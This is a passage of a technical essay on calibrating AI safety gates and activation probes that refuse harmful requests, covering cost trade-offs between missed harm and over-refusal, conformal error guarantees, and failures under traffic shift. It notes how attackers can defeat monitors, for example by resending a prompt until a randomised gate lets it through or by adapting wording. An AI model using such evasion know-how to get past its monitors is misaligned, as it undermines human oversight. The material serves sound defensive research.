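*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) explains that the approach is popular in medical screening because some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to express as costs. Huang also shows that fitting a classifier and setting its threshold on the same data is risky. In simulations with a target of detecting 95% of cases, classifiers built this way detected fewer than 95% on average in new data. This is one reason to use a separate calibration set, although the threshold is still subject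 to chance, which the next section addresses.

### When the methods choose the same threshold

For fixed traffic and a score that orders requests correctly, every method described here leads to the same form of rule, which is to refuse every request that scores above some threshold. Cost-based and Neyman-Pearson classification do require different information from the operator, and *Instance-Based Classification through Hypothesis Testing* (2019) calls them "fundamentally different approaches".

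Franc and colleagues prove this for three of them: stating a cost of rejection, limiting the selective risk and fixing a minimum coverage. An over-refusal budget fits the same pattern. Huang's analysis includes the ratio of the two classes' densities at the threshold, which is the rate at which a small shift of the threshold exchanges one error rate for the other. With $f_0$ for the density of scores among harmless requests and $f_1$ for the density among harmful ones, a gate with threshold $\tau$ makes the same decisions as a cost rule with the price

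$$\frac{M}{R} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,f_0(\tau)}{\pi\,f_1(\tau)}$$

Each method can therefore produce any threshold that another can. They produce the same threshold only if the operator picks matching numbers, and those numbers stop matching when the prevalence of harmful requests changes. The table starts from the 90% setting and shows what each method would do if harmful requests became ten times as common but otherwise looked the same.

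| What the operator fixes | Value at the 90% setting | Response to ten times the prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a miss | Between 30 and 800 | Refuse more |
| Over-refusal rate | 1% | No change |
| Miss rate | 10% | No change |
| Selective risk | 1 in 9,891 | Refuse more |
| Coverage | 98.9% | Miss a larger share of harmful requests |

Holding coverage at 98.9% is counterproductive when attacks increase. If there are 10,000 harmful requests, the gate at its old threshold would refuse 9,000 of them and 9,900 harmless ones, 18,900 in total. Coverage of 98.9% permits only 10,890 refusals, so the operator would have to make the gate more lenient. A coverage target makes sense when there is a practical limit on refusals, such as how many cases human reviewers can handle a day, but it is a poor way to set a safety threshold.

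Error-rate budgets don't take prevalence into account, so the threshold stays the same when prevalence changes. Neyman and Pearson acknowledge, in *The testing of statistical hypotheses in relation to probabilities a priori*, that their earlier method "did not involve any detailed consideration" of prior probabilities. This makes a budget easy to apply when nobody knows the prevalence, but the relative weight it implies for missed harm and over-refusal changes with prevalence, without anyone deciding to change it.

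A limit on selective risk applies to the average over answered requests, not to each request. Franc and colleagues show that the best rule accepts some cases whose individual risk is above the target, because safer cases bring the average down. In the running example, a threshold of 1/101 would let through some requests with nearly a 1% chance of harm, although only about 0.01% of all answered requests are harmful.

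Under Franc and colleagues' general rule, if many cases have a risk equal to the threshold, the system may have to accept some of them at random to meet its target exactly. Kramár and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit randomness by sending the same request until it gets through, so a safety gate should always treat the same prompt the same way.

### The price behind Gemini's weights

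Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They explain that attacks are very rare (they wrote "true negatives", presumably a slip) and that a gate should almost never flag ordinary prompts but can occasionally refuse a security question.

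These weights apply to rates, not individual errors, so they don't mean that a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a miss. The two rates refer to groups of very different sizes. In the running example, one percentage point of over-refusal affects 9,990 people, while one percentage point of misses is 10 harmful requests.

The data used to set the thresholds contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the procedure minimised $50r + 5m$. The average cost per request is $(1-\pi)R\,r + \pi M\,m$. Minimising the two expressions gives the same threshold if their terms are in the same proportion, which means

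$$\frac{M}{R} = \frac{5}{50} \times \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an earlier version of the study, in which missed attacks had a weight of 1.

| Prevalence of attacks | Price of a miss with a weight of 5 | Price of a miss with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

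If one request in a thousand is an attack, the weights make a miss count about 100 times as much as a wrongful refusal. A wrongful refusal would count more than a miss only if attacks made up more than about 9% of traffic. Kramár and colleagues do not report how common attacks are in Google's traffic, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual ratio.

The researchers changed the weight from 1 to 5 because the earlier version led to what they call extremely high miss rates. For the rolling attention probe they selected, the change reduced missed short attacks from 16.71% to 8.58% and raised false alarms on ordinary prompts from 0.21% to 0.7%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that is about 81 more attacks caught and 4,900 more wrongful refusals per million requests, or about 60 wrongful refusals for each extra attack caught. As expected, this falls between the two limits of 20 and 100 wrongful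 refusals per extra attack caught, so the change is worth making under the higher limit but not the lower one.

The low weight on the false alarm rate for security questions can also make refusing one of them count for more than refusing an ordinary request, although the researchers seem to have intended the opposite. If security questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, a weight of 2 makes refusing one count about four times as much, because the weight is 25 times smaller than the one for ordinary requests but the group is 99 times smaller. Refusing a security question would count for less only if such questions made up more than about 4% of harmless traffic.

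This weight had no effect on the thresholds because the data used to set them contained no security questions. The change from 1 to 5 raised the selected probe's false alarm rate on short security questions from 2.01% to 6.71%, but the procedure did not account for that increase.

### Who pays, and who sets the price

Security professionals would therefore face a disproportionate share of the gate's mistakes. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur et al., 2025) describes a similar problem with medical and legal discussions, which safety filters may flag because they resemble harmful content. A single over-refusal rate does not show how these mistakes vary across users and topics.

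Replacing a probe with a better one can reduce both missed harm and over-refusal. In the Gemini study, the rolling attention probe had fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts and missed fewer short attacks than the mean linear probe. Kumar and colleagues, whose company sells such filters, overlook this option when they argue that any attempt to reduce the remaining risk must make a system less useful. Their argument does apply to moving the threshold on a single probe, where reducing misses either increases refusals or leaves them unchanged. An operator should therefore check whether a better probe would reduce both errors before weighing one against the other.

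The people harmed by a miss, such as the victims of a phishing attack or a poisoning, usually have no relationship with the company whose model helped the attacker. A wrongful refusal affects a customer, who may complain or leave. A company that considers only its revenue would therefore give misses too little weight. One that fears lawsuits or bad publicity may give them too much, because a single harmful answer can make the news and thousands of needless refusals rarely do.

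Even people who agree on whose interests count may disagree about the size of $M$, the extra harm that results from the answer, averaged over everyone who sends such a request. Most requesters may never act on the answer, and some could find the same information in a library. Someone who thinks one requester in a thousand would cause serious harm because of the answer will set $M$ a thousand times as high as someone who thinks it is one in a million, and little data could settle the disagreement.

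Many statisticians prefer not to state costs, which can be hard to set or compare. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine assigning a cost to disengaging a car's autopilot, and Franc and colleagues note that the two costs may be in different physical units. An error budget, such as "refuse at most 1% of harmless requests", seems to avoid this difficulty because it doesn't require putting a value on preventing a poisoning.

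An over-refusal budget implicitly sets how many wrongful refusals an operator will accept to stop one more harmful request. In the running example, moving the gate from 0.1% to 1% over-refusal adds 30 wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. If the prevalence falls to 0.01% and the budget stays at 1%, the same step adds 300. An operator who would have rejected that trade-off if asked has then accepted it by leaving the budget unchanged.

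A defender of budgets could reply that no group of users should have more than 2% of its harmless requests refused, whatever the benefit to others, just as a court should not convict more innocent people merely because crime has risen. This position is coherent and justifies setting a limit for each group, but it does not justify a particular number. Choosing 2% rather than 1% still means accepting more wrongful refusals to prevent more harm.

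A fixed limit on the over-refusal rate is also practical because an operator can check it on harmless traffic without knowing the prevalence of harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on the false alarm rate to compare probes, but found the results confusing because they changed abruptly at the limit. A sensible compromise is to set the gate's threshold using a limit on over-refusal, calculate the implied trade-off between missed harm and over-refusal whenever there is a new estimate of the prevalence, and change the limit if nobody is willing to defend that trade-off.

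The people involved do not need to agree on exactly how much worse a missed harm is than an over-refusal. Of the three settings in the running example, the 90% setting is best if one missed harm counts as much as about 30 to 800 over-refusals, so someone who favours 50 and someone who favours 500 would choose the same gate. If the model independently refuses 95% of harmful requests, that range becomes 600 to 16,000, and both would choose the 60% setting. Their tenfold disagreement matters less here than how often the model complies with the attacks it actually receives, which the operator can measure.

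## Conformal guarantees on the two error rates

If an operator sets the threshold so that the gate refuses 1% of a harmless calibration set, the gate may refuse more or less than 1% of new harmless requests, because a different calibration sample would have produced a different threshold. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, uses the calibration set to calculate a limit on the error rate that accounts for the set's size. The limit holds however accurate the probe is, but it requires the calibration examples and the new requests to be exchangeable, an assumption that real traffic often violates.

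### Ranking a new request among harmless ones

Suppose an operator uses a trained probe to score $n$ harmless prompts that played no part in its training, and then scores a new harmless prompt. If the $n+1$ prompts are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. Its chance of being among the $k$ highest is therefore $k/(n+1)$.

A gate that refuses only requests in the top $k$ refuses a harmless request with exactly this probability. To keep it at or below a limit $\alpha$, the operator chooses

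$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 harmless prompts and a limit of 1%, $k$ is 10. The gate then refuses any request that scores above the tenth-highest harmless score.

The same rule can take the form of a conformal p-value, as it does in the work of Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*. The p-value is the share of all $n+1$ scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one:

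$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The gate refuses when $p(x) \le \alpha$, which keeps its over-refusal rate at or below $\alpha$. Tied scores raise the p-value, so they can only make the gate refuse less.

A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of harmless requests score this high, not that the request has a 1% chance of being harmless. In the running example, where one request in a thousand is harmful, most requests with a p-value of 0.01 or less are harmless.

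The argument makes no assumption about the probe's quality, so meeting the limit doesn't show that the probe is good. A probe that scored requests at random would also refuse 1% of harmless requests, but it would catch only 1% of harmful ones.

With $n$ harmless prompts, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. For 50 prompts that is about 2%, so a gate with a limit of 1% would never refuse anything. A gate with that limit needs at least 99 prompts.

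### The same argument for harmful requests

To limit the miss rate to $\alpha$, the operator scores $n$ harmful prompts and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. The gate refuses every request that scores at or above the threshold. A new harmful request gets through only if it scores below the threshold, which would place it among the $k$ lowest of the $n+1$ scores. The chance of this is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. With 199 harmful prompts and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score.

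Each class-wise threshold uses examples of only one class, and neither requires an estimate of the prevalence. The limit on over-refusal holds for any threshold at or above the first value, and the limit on misses holds for any threshold at or below the second. If the first value is higher than the second, no single threshold satisfies both limits.

In the running example, the probe catches 90% of harmful requests while refusing 1% of harmless ones, and it catches 95% while refusing 5%. With a very large calibration set, an operator could just about limit over-refusals to 1% and misses to 10%, but could not limit over-refusals to 1% and misses to 5%. More calibration data would not help, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. The operator has to relax one of the limits, find a better probe, or handle requests between the two thresholds differently, for example by giving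 them a second check.

### An average over calibration sets

The guarantees so far are averages. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the expectation is over both the calibration data and the new example. But an operator usually draws one calibration set and uses the resulting threshold for months.

If the 999 harmless scores in the example are independent and have no ties, the gate's true over-refusal rate follows a beta distribution with a mean of 1%. The rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine in ten calibration sets, which corresponds to 5,400 to 15,700 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests, where the operator expected 9,990. It is above 1% for about 46% of calibration sets.

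Bista and colleagues measured how much the false positive rate varied between calibration sets by drawing random subsets of 2,000 harmless emails. With 100 emails, the rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, as large as its mean. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They report a standard deviation of zero for the full 2,000 only because there is just one subset of that size. A fresh set of 2,000 emails would give a somewhat different threshold.

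A stronger guarantee limits the true error rate of the chosen threshold with a stated confidence, such as 95%. Let $\delta$ be the accepted chance of failure, here 5%, and let the threshold be the $r$-th highest harmless score. Its true over-refusal rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if fewer than $r$ of the $n$ calibration prompts fell into the top $\alpha$ of the true distribution. The number that fall there follows a binomial distribution, so the operator picks the largest $r$ for which

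$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le r-1\big) \le \delta$$

With 999 prompts, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, this gives $r=5$. The gate has to use the fifth-highest harmless score instead of the tenth, and its over-refusal rate will average 0.5% rather than 1%. With 10,000 prompts, $r$ is 84 and the average rises to 0.84%, so a larger calibration set brings the average closer to the limit.

Gao applies an equivalent rule to activation probes and derives the smallest usable sample from it. The most cautious choice is $r=1$, the highest harmless score. It fails if none of the prompts fell into the top $\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping this at or below $\delta$ requires

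$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| Limit on the error rate | Examples needed for the average guarantee | Examples needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The table applies to both error rates. Most operators can collect 2,995 harmless prompts in a day, but 2,995 harmful prompts that resemble future attacks are much harder to collect.

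At these minimum sizes the threshold also depends on a single extreme example. If one of the harmful prompts is a mislabeled harmless one, its low score may become the threshold, and the gate will refuse much of the traffic. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. A harmful prompt among the harmless ones raises the threshold, so the gate stays within its limit on over-refusal but lets more attacks through. OR-Bench gives 1.8% as a possible share of harmful prompts among its supposedly harmless ones. At that rate, 999 such prompts would include about 18 harmful ones, and the ten highest scores could all belong to them. With a limit of 1%, the gate would then miss nearly half of all similar attacks.

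Gao adds that the confidence guarantee requires independent examples, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Ten rewordings of one request contain much less information than ten unrelated requests. One of Gao's tests, on a software agent that worked in a customer database, had only 23 independent negative examples, fewer than the 29 needed for a limit of 10%. No threshold qualified, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao rightly reports this as a failure to find a threshold, not as a false alarm rate of zero.

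Each of these limits applies to a single request. If the chance of a wrongful refusal is 5% each time and the refusals are independent, a person who sends 20 harmless requests has a 64% chance of at least one refusal. At 1%, the chance is still 18%.

### Conformal risk control

A miss has counted as one error so far, whatever its consequences. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of different sizes. Let $\lambda$ measure how strict the gate is, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on calibration example $i$ at that strictness. The loss must never rise as the gate becomes stricter, and it must never exceed some maximum $B$. The method picks the most lenient setting that satisfies

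$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and the expected loss on the next example is then at most $\alpha$.

The extra $B$ stands in for the unknown loss of the next example. Suppose the operator knew that loss and chose the most lenient setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ examples is at most $\alpha$. Under exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that setting equals the average, which is at most $\alpha$. The real method uses the largest possible loss, $B$, for the new example, so its setting is at least as strict, and a stricter setting cannot increase the loss. If the loss is 1 for a missed harmful request and 0 otherwise, the formula gives the $k$-th lowest harmful score, as before.

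In one of their tests, a model marked the pixels of growths in images of the gut. The loss was the share of a growth's pixels that the model missed, and the limit on the average loss was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration, the mean loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average stayed within the limit, as guaranteed, but the loss was above 10% in many individual splits.

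For a gate, the loss could be the severity of a missed request. But the term $B/(n+1)$ means this requires many harmful calibration prompts when the worst harm is far worse than the usual one. In the earlier figures, a missed phishing request counts as much as 10 wrongful refusals and a missed nerve agent request as much as 100,000. With 999 harmful calibration prompts, that term alone is 100. The method then could not guarantee an average loss below 100 per harmful request, even if the gate missed nothing in calibration, and for any lower limit it would refuse everything. A limit of 10 would require at least 9,999 harmful prompts.

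Selective risk, the share of harmful requests among those the system answers, violates the condition that the loss never rises as the gate gets stricter. A stricter gate may remove proportionally more harmless requests than harmful ones, which raises the share. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever limit the operator chose. Replacing each loss with the highest loss at any stricter setting can repair this, but it works well only if the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) addresses the general case.

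### A limit that an open gate meets

The choice of examples to average over matters as much as the method. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use conformal risk control to decide which actions a phone-operating agent may carry out by itself. A fine-tuned model gives each proposed action a risk score $s$, and the agent carries out the action if the score is at most $\tau$. With $\ell = 1$ for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

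$$L(\tau) = \ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s \le \tau\}$$

so only a harmful action that the agent carries out counts. The method picks the highest $\tau$ at which the sum of the losses, plus one, divided by $n+1$, is at most $\alpha$.

In the running example, only 0.1% of the chatbot's requests are harmful. If the gate refuses nothing, 0.1% of all requests lead to a harmful answer, which already meets a limit of 1% on this loss. A calibration set of 9,999 requests from ordinary traffic would contain about 10 harmful ones, so the formula would give $(10+1)/10{,}000 = 0.11\%$ for the most lenient threshold. The method would choose that threshold, and the guarantee would hold but be useless, because the gate would not refuse any harmful requests.

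The share of requests that are both harmful and answered is the prevalence $\pi$ times the miss rate $m$. Limiting this share to $\alpha$ therefore limits the miss rate only to $\alpha/\pi$, which is no restriction at all if harmful requests are rarer than $\alpha$. In the example, where 0.1% of requests are harmful, a miss rate of at most 10% requires a limit of 0.01%. That takes at least 9,999 calibration requests, and with exactly that number the gate must catch all of the 10 or so harmful ones. A class-wise threshold gives the same average guarantee with only nine harmful prompts and no harmless ones.

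Feng and colleagues also say a 1% limit means that, on average, at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula averages over all proposed actions, including those the gate stops. If the agent carries out only a fifth of the proposed actions, up to 5% of those it carries out may be harmful.

CORA's results show that a conformal limit on the harm rate can be easy to meet. On phone tasks written to be harmful, GPT-5, Gemini-3 and the AutoGLM agent had harm rates of 0.40%, 0.84% and 3.58% without any gate, and CORA had 4.37%. All four rates are below the 5% limit used in CORA's ablation tests. CORA was much better than the alternatives at deciding when to intervene, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 85%, against 57% for the next best. That is a good reason to use CORA, but the advantage comes from its scoring model, and the conformal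 limit does not guarantee it.

### Learn-then-Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a method that works for any kind of loss and gives a guarantee with a stated confidence. It treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator lists candidate thresholds. For each one, the hypothesis is that its true error rate is above $\alpha$, and the operator calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if that were so. For errors that either happen or do not, with $e$ errors among $n$ examples, this probability is at most

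$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le e\big)$$

If the probability is small enough, the operator rejects the hypothesis and accepts the threshold.

Testing many thresholds raises the chance of approving a bad one. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of candidates. A better option for a gate is to fix the order of the tests in advance. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, moves to more lenient ones and stops at the first that fails. This procedure can approve a bad threshold only if it approves the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$, so no further correction is necessary.

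The table shows what this means for a gate with 200 harmful calibration prompts and a 10% limit on the miss rate. The last two rows also use 95% confidence.

| Method | Misses allowed among the 200 prompts |
|---|---|
| Conformal threshold, average guarantee | 19 |
| Learn-then-Test in a fixed order | 12 |
| Learn-then-Test with Bonferroni, 100 candidates | 7 |

The method does not require a monotone loss, so it can also limit the error rate among the cases a system answers. The operator counts errors only in the calibration examples that pass the threshold and sets $n$ to the number of those examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this for image classification and exclude thresholds that fewer than 25 examples pass.

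The method can also limit several error rates at once, provided that a threshold passes the test for each. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a probe that reads the internal states of a robot's control model and predicts that the robot is about to fail. The aim was to limit false alarms and guarantee that the probe catches a certain share of failures before they happen. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the targets, no threshold passed both tests, even with lenient false-alarm limits of 15% to 50%. This can happen because the probe separates failures from successes too poorly or because the calibration set is too small, and in either case the operator finds out before using the probe. When the method did return a threshold, both limits held in every run on the kinds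 of tasks used for calibration.

Upper limits on both error rates also give a lower limit on the share of alarms that are correct, provided the operator knows how common the target event is. Podolinsky and colleagues obtain lower limits of 58% to 71% for robot failure alarms. For the gate in the running example, guaranteed limits of 1% on over-refusal and 10% on misses would give a lower limit of only 8%, because harmful requests are much rarer than robot failures.

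Learn-then-Test does not need a score. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) applies it to language models that read a text and reply only with a decision to block or allow it. These models have no threshold to adjust, so the candidates are 20 different instructions for the model. The operator keeps those whose missed-attack rate passes the test and picks the one that lets the most harmless texts through. In 4 of 12 settings for detecting prompt injection, none of the 20 passed. A second method, which rewrites the instructions using restricted feedback from the tests, found an acceptable one in all 12. The guarantee covers one attempt per attack, so it does not apply to an attacker who keeps sending variations until one gets through.

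### Does the threshold search of Ashok and May earn its guarantee?

Ashok and May were early to apply conformal prediction to probes that read only the prompt. Their probe estimates how the model will behave and gives a prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the model generates its answer as usual.

Most of their tests measure how much computation the probe saves. Llama-3.1-8B classified texts from 27 datasets by first writing an explanation and then naming a class. When the probe was confident, the system skipped the explanation and returned the probe's predicted class. This reduced the computation used for generation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points on any dataset. With probes trained and calibrated on other datasets for the same kind of task, the saving was 81% and accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average.

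A probe also predicted whether the model would refuse. On WildJailbreak, a collection of malicious and harmless prompts, the probe was confident about 83% of the prompts, and over 90% of these predictions matched what the model then did. It was confident about 44% of the questions in one set of answerable and unanswerable questions and about 15% in another. The probe predicts the model's own refusals, so the WildJailbreak figure doesn't measure what share of attacks it catches.

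Predictions were slightly less accurate for longer outputs (correlation about −0.06). Format errors were harder to predict. When the task was to predict whether the output would follow a prescribed JSON structure, as few as 84% of confident predictions were correct, below the 90% target.

A conformal classifier may return more than one label, and the theorem that Ashok and May cite guarantees that the returned set contains the true label in at least 90% of all cases. They write that the confident predictions have a provable guarantee of being right at least 90% of the time, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Suppose the classifier returns both "will refuse" and "will answer" for 800 of 1,000 prompts. These sets always contain the true label but don't predict what the model will do. For the other 200 prompts, the classifier returns a single label and is wrong half the time. The true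 label is then in the set for 900 of the 1,000 prompts, but the single-label predictions are right only 50% of the time.

Their actual procedure differs from the one in the theorem. It searches for the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on the validation data are right. This targets the right quantity but does not allow for chance. If a probe is right 80% of the time regardless of its confidence, and only ten validation examples lie above some threshold, there is a 38% chance that at least nine of them are right and the threshold qualifies. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will qualify by luck. The stated guarantee therefore does not hold for this procedure, and the figures above 90% are only measurements on test data, though mostly good ones.

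Learn-then-Test would easily fix the threshold search. If the error limit is 10% and the probe is confident on 200 validation examples, the current search accepts a threshold with 20 errors. Testing thresholds in a fixed order at 95% confidence would allow at most 12. The probe would then make fewer predictions, and none if it were confident on fewer than 29 validation examples.

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to bound the error rate among answered questions directly. Their system scores the finished answer, so it is not a gate in the sense used here, but the same statistics would apply to a probe. They bound the share of questions the system answers and the share of correct answers it keeps, then combine these bounds with the model's overall accuracy using Bayes' rule. They estimate that accuracy from the calibration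 set but treat it as exact, so the result is a sensible approximation, not a strict guarantee. On average across six datasets, 75% of the answers the system gave were correct.

### When the scores are too coarse

The main experiment of Bista and colleagues shows that a valid limit can still have drawbacks. They wanted to flag phishing and ordinary spam with a false positive rate of at most 1%. To score the emails, they trained BERT, a small language model, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability. For each of the three models, they compared a threshold tuned on validation data with a conformal threshold computed from 2,000 harmless emails.

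| Model | Distinct scores | Caught, tuned threshold | False positives, tuned threshold | Caught, conformal threshold | False positives, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

The conformal threshold kept the false positive rate within the 1% limit for all three models. For BERT, this barely reduced the share of unwanted emails caught. GPT-4o used only ten different scores, and many emails shared each of them. Because a threshold can only fall between two scores, the closest available false positive rates were about 1.5% and about 0.1%. Only the second met the limit, and using it reduced the share of unwanted emails caught by 32 percentage points. Bista and colleagues conclude that nobody should use GPT-4o in this form with a limit of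 1%.

The comparison probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. If Claude's tuned threshold had really flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 harmless validation emails, chance could hardly explain a rate of 4% on similar test emails. Ties are a more likely cause. The top 1% of the harmless scores ended in the middle of a group of equal scores, and the tuned rule flagged the whole group. Setting the threshold just above that group would have avoided most of the excess without any conformal correction. As Bista and colleagues acknowledge, the conformal method does not improve the ranking, and a well-chosen ordinary threshold can make the same decisions.

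Finer scores help. Averaging three GPT-4o scores per email, each generated with some randomness, raised the number of distinct scores from 33 for a single random run to 105. The share caught rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false positives at about 0.5% in both cases. Breaking ties at random raised the share caught to 80% without further calls to the model, but 17% of the decisions then depended on a random number, which makes random tie-breaking a poor choice for a safety gate.

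Probe scores rarely tie. Each score comes from a weighted sum of thousands of activations, so two different prompts almost never get the same value unless the system rounds the scores or many of them crowd near 0 or 1. An operator can avoid the crowding by setting the threshold on the weighted sum itself, before the system maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

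## When deployed traffic or the model changes

The guarantees in the previous section require new requests to be exchangeable with the calibration examples. That stops being true when a service attracts a new group of users, when attackers change their wording, or when the developer updates the model whose activations the probe reads. The table shows how four kinds of change affect a limit on the over-refusal rate, set on harmless prompts, and a limit on the miss rate, set on harmful ones.

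| What changes | Over-refusal limit | Miss-rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | May fail | Still holds |
| Prevalence of harmful requests | Still holds | Still holds |
| Harmful requests | Still holds | May fail |
| The model | May fail | May fail |

A change in prevalence leaves both limits intact if each kind of request looks the same as before, because each limit concerns only one kind. But it affects every quantity that depends on both kinds, such as the probability of harm at a given score, the selective risk, or an error limit averaged over all requests. Suppose the operator's limit is that 1% of all requests may be harmful and get through. If 5% of traffic is harmful and the gate misses 20% of it, the gate exactly meets that limit. If harmful requests rise to 20% of traffic and the gate still misses 20% of them, 4% of all requests are harmful and get through.

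*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version of this problem. A model selects lung cancer patients who need no human review, and 22.8% of all the patients have the event it is meant to predict. A guarantee that covers 90% of all patients still allows errors on up to 44% (0.1/0.228) of those who have the event. Correcting the scores for prevalence reduced the number of reviews, partly by exempting patients who had the event. A separate threshold for patients with the event avoided these errors, but it sent nearly everyone to review because the pilot data contained too few such patients.

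Changes in harmful requests are the hardest to plan for. Attackers deliberately adapt their requests to the gate, which violates exchangeability, and no current probe is robust to such attackers.

### How far an error rate can move

Let $P$ be the distribution of harmless requests during calibration and $Q$ their distribution in deployment. The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to any event $A$:

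$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

A refusal is one such event, so its probability cannot change by more than this distance. If the conformal threshold keeps the over-refusal rate at or below $\alpha$ during calibration, then in deployment

$$\text{over-refusal rate} \le \alpha + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the general form of this bound. If 5% of harmless requests start to come from a new group of users and the rest stay the same, the distance is at most 5%, and a 1% limit on the share of harmless requests refused becomes 6% at worst. The actual share comes close to 6% if the gate refuses every request from the new group. The same argument applies to the miss rate, with harmful requests in place of harmless ones.

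Operators can rarely calculate this bound, because estimating the distance between two distributions of text is impractical. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. A gate's decision depends only on whether a score exceeds a threshold, so operators need only compare how often scores exceed each possible threshold before and after the change. The largest difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses this distance to derive conformal bounds that are generally tighter.

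Suppose the calibration software rounds scores to four decimals and the deployed software does not. Almost every deployed score will be a value that never occurred in calibration. The total-variation distance is therefore close to 1, which makes the bound useless, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is close to 0 and the gate works as before.

### From curated prompts to real users

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the calibration prompts are tidier than real traffic. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, including a linear probe, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of curated instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had written, taken from ToxicChat and WildChat.

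One detector, MTK, compares each prompt at several layers with prompts known to be harmless or malicious. It flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The table shows results for the linear probe. Detection is averaged over twelve jailbreak families, and the last two columns use thresholds recalibrated on ToxicChat.

| Model | ToxicChat refused | WildChat refused | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, new 5% threshold | Attacks detected, new 1% threshold |
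|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

The Dolly threshold came from 200 prompts, so chance could push the over-refusal rate to about 9%, but very probably not to 20%. Part of the excess probably arose because Dolly also supplied 300 of the probe's 800 harmless training prompts. No prompt was used for both training and calibration, but the probe gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. Calibration prompts therefore need to come from different sources than the training prompts.

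This overlap cannot fully explain the result, because a gradient-based detector and a simple text baseline also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat for every model, and neither uses Dolly as reference data. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts carried over better to the other, though not exactly.

Recalibration corrected the over-refusal rate but reduced detection. The probe's apparent detection rate of 77% to 95% had depended on refusing far more harmless prompts than intended. When refusals of harmless prompts were limited to 1%, the highest average detection rate for any of the four detectors on any model was 41.6%.

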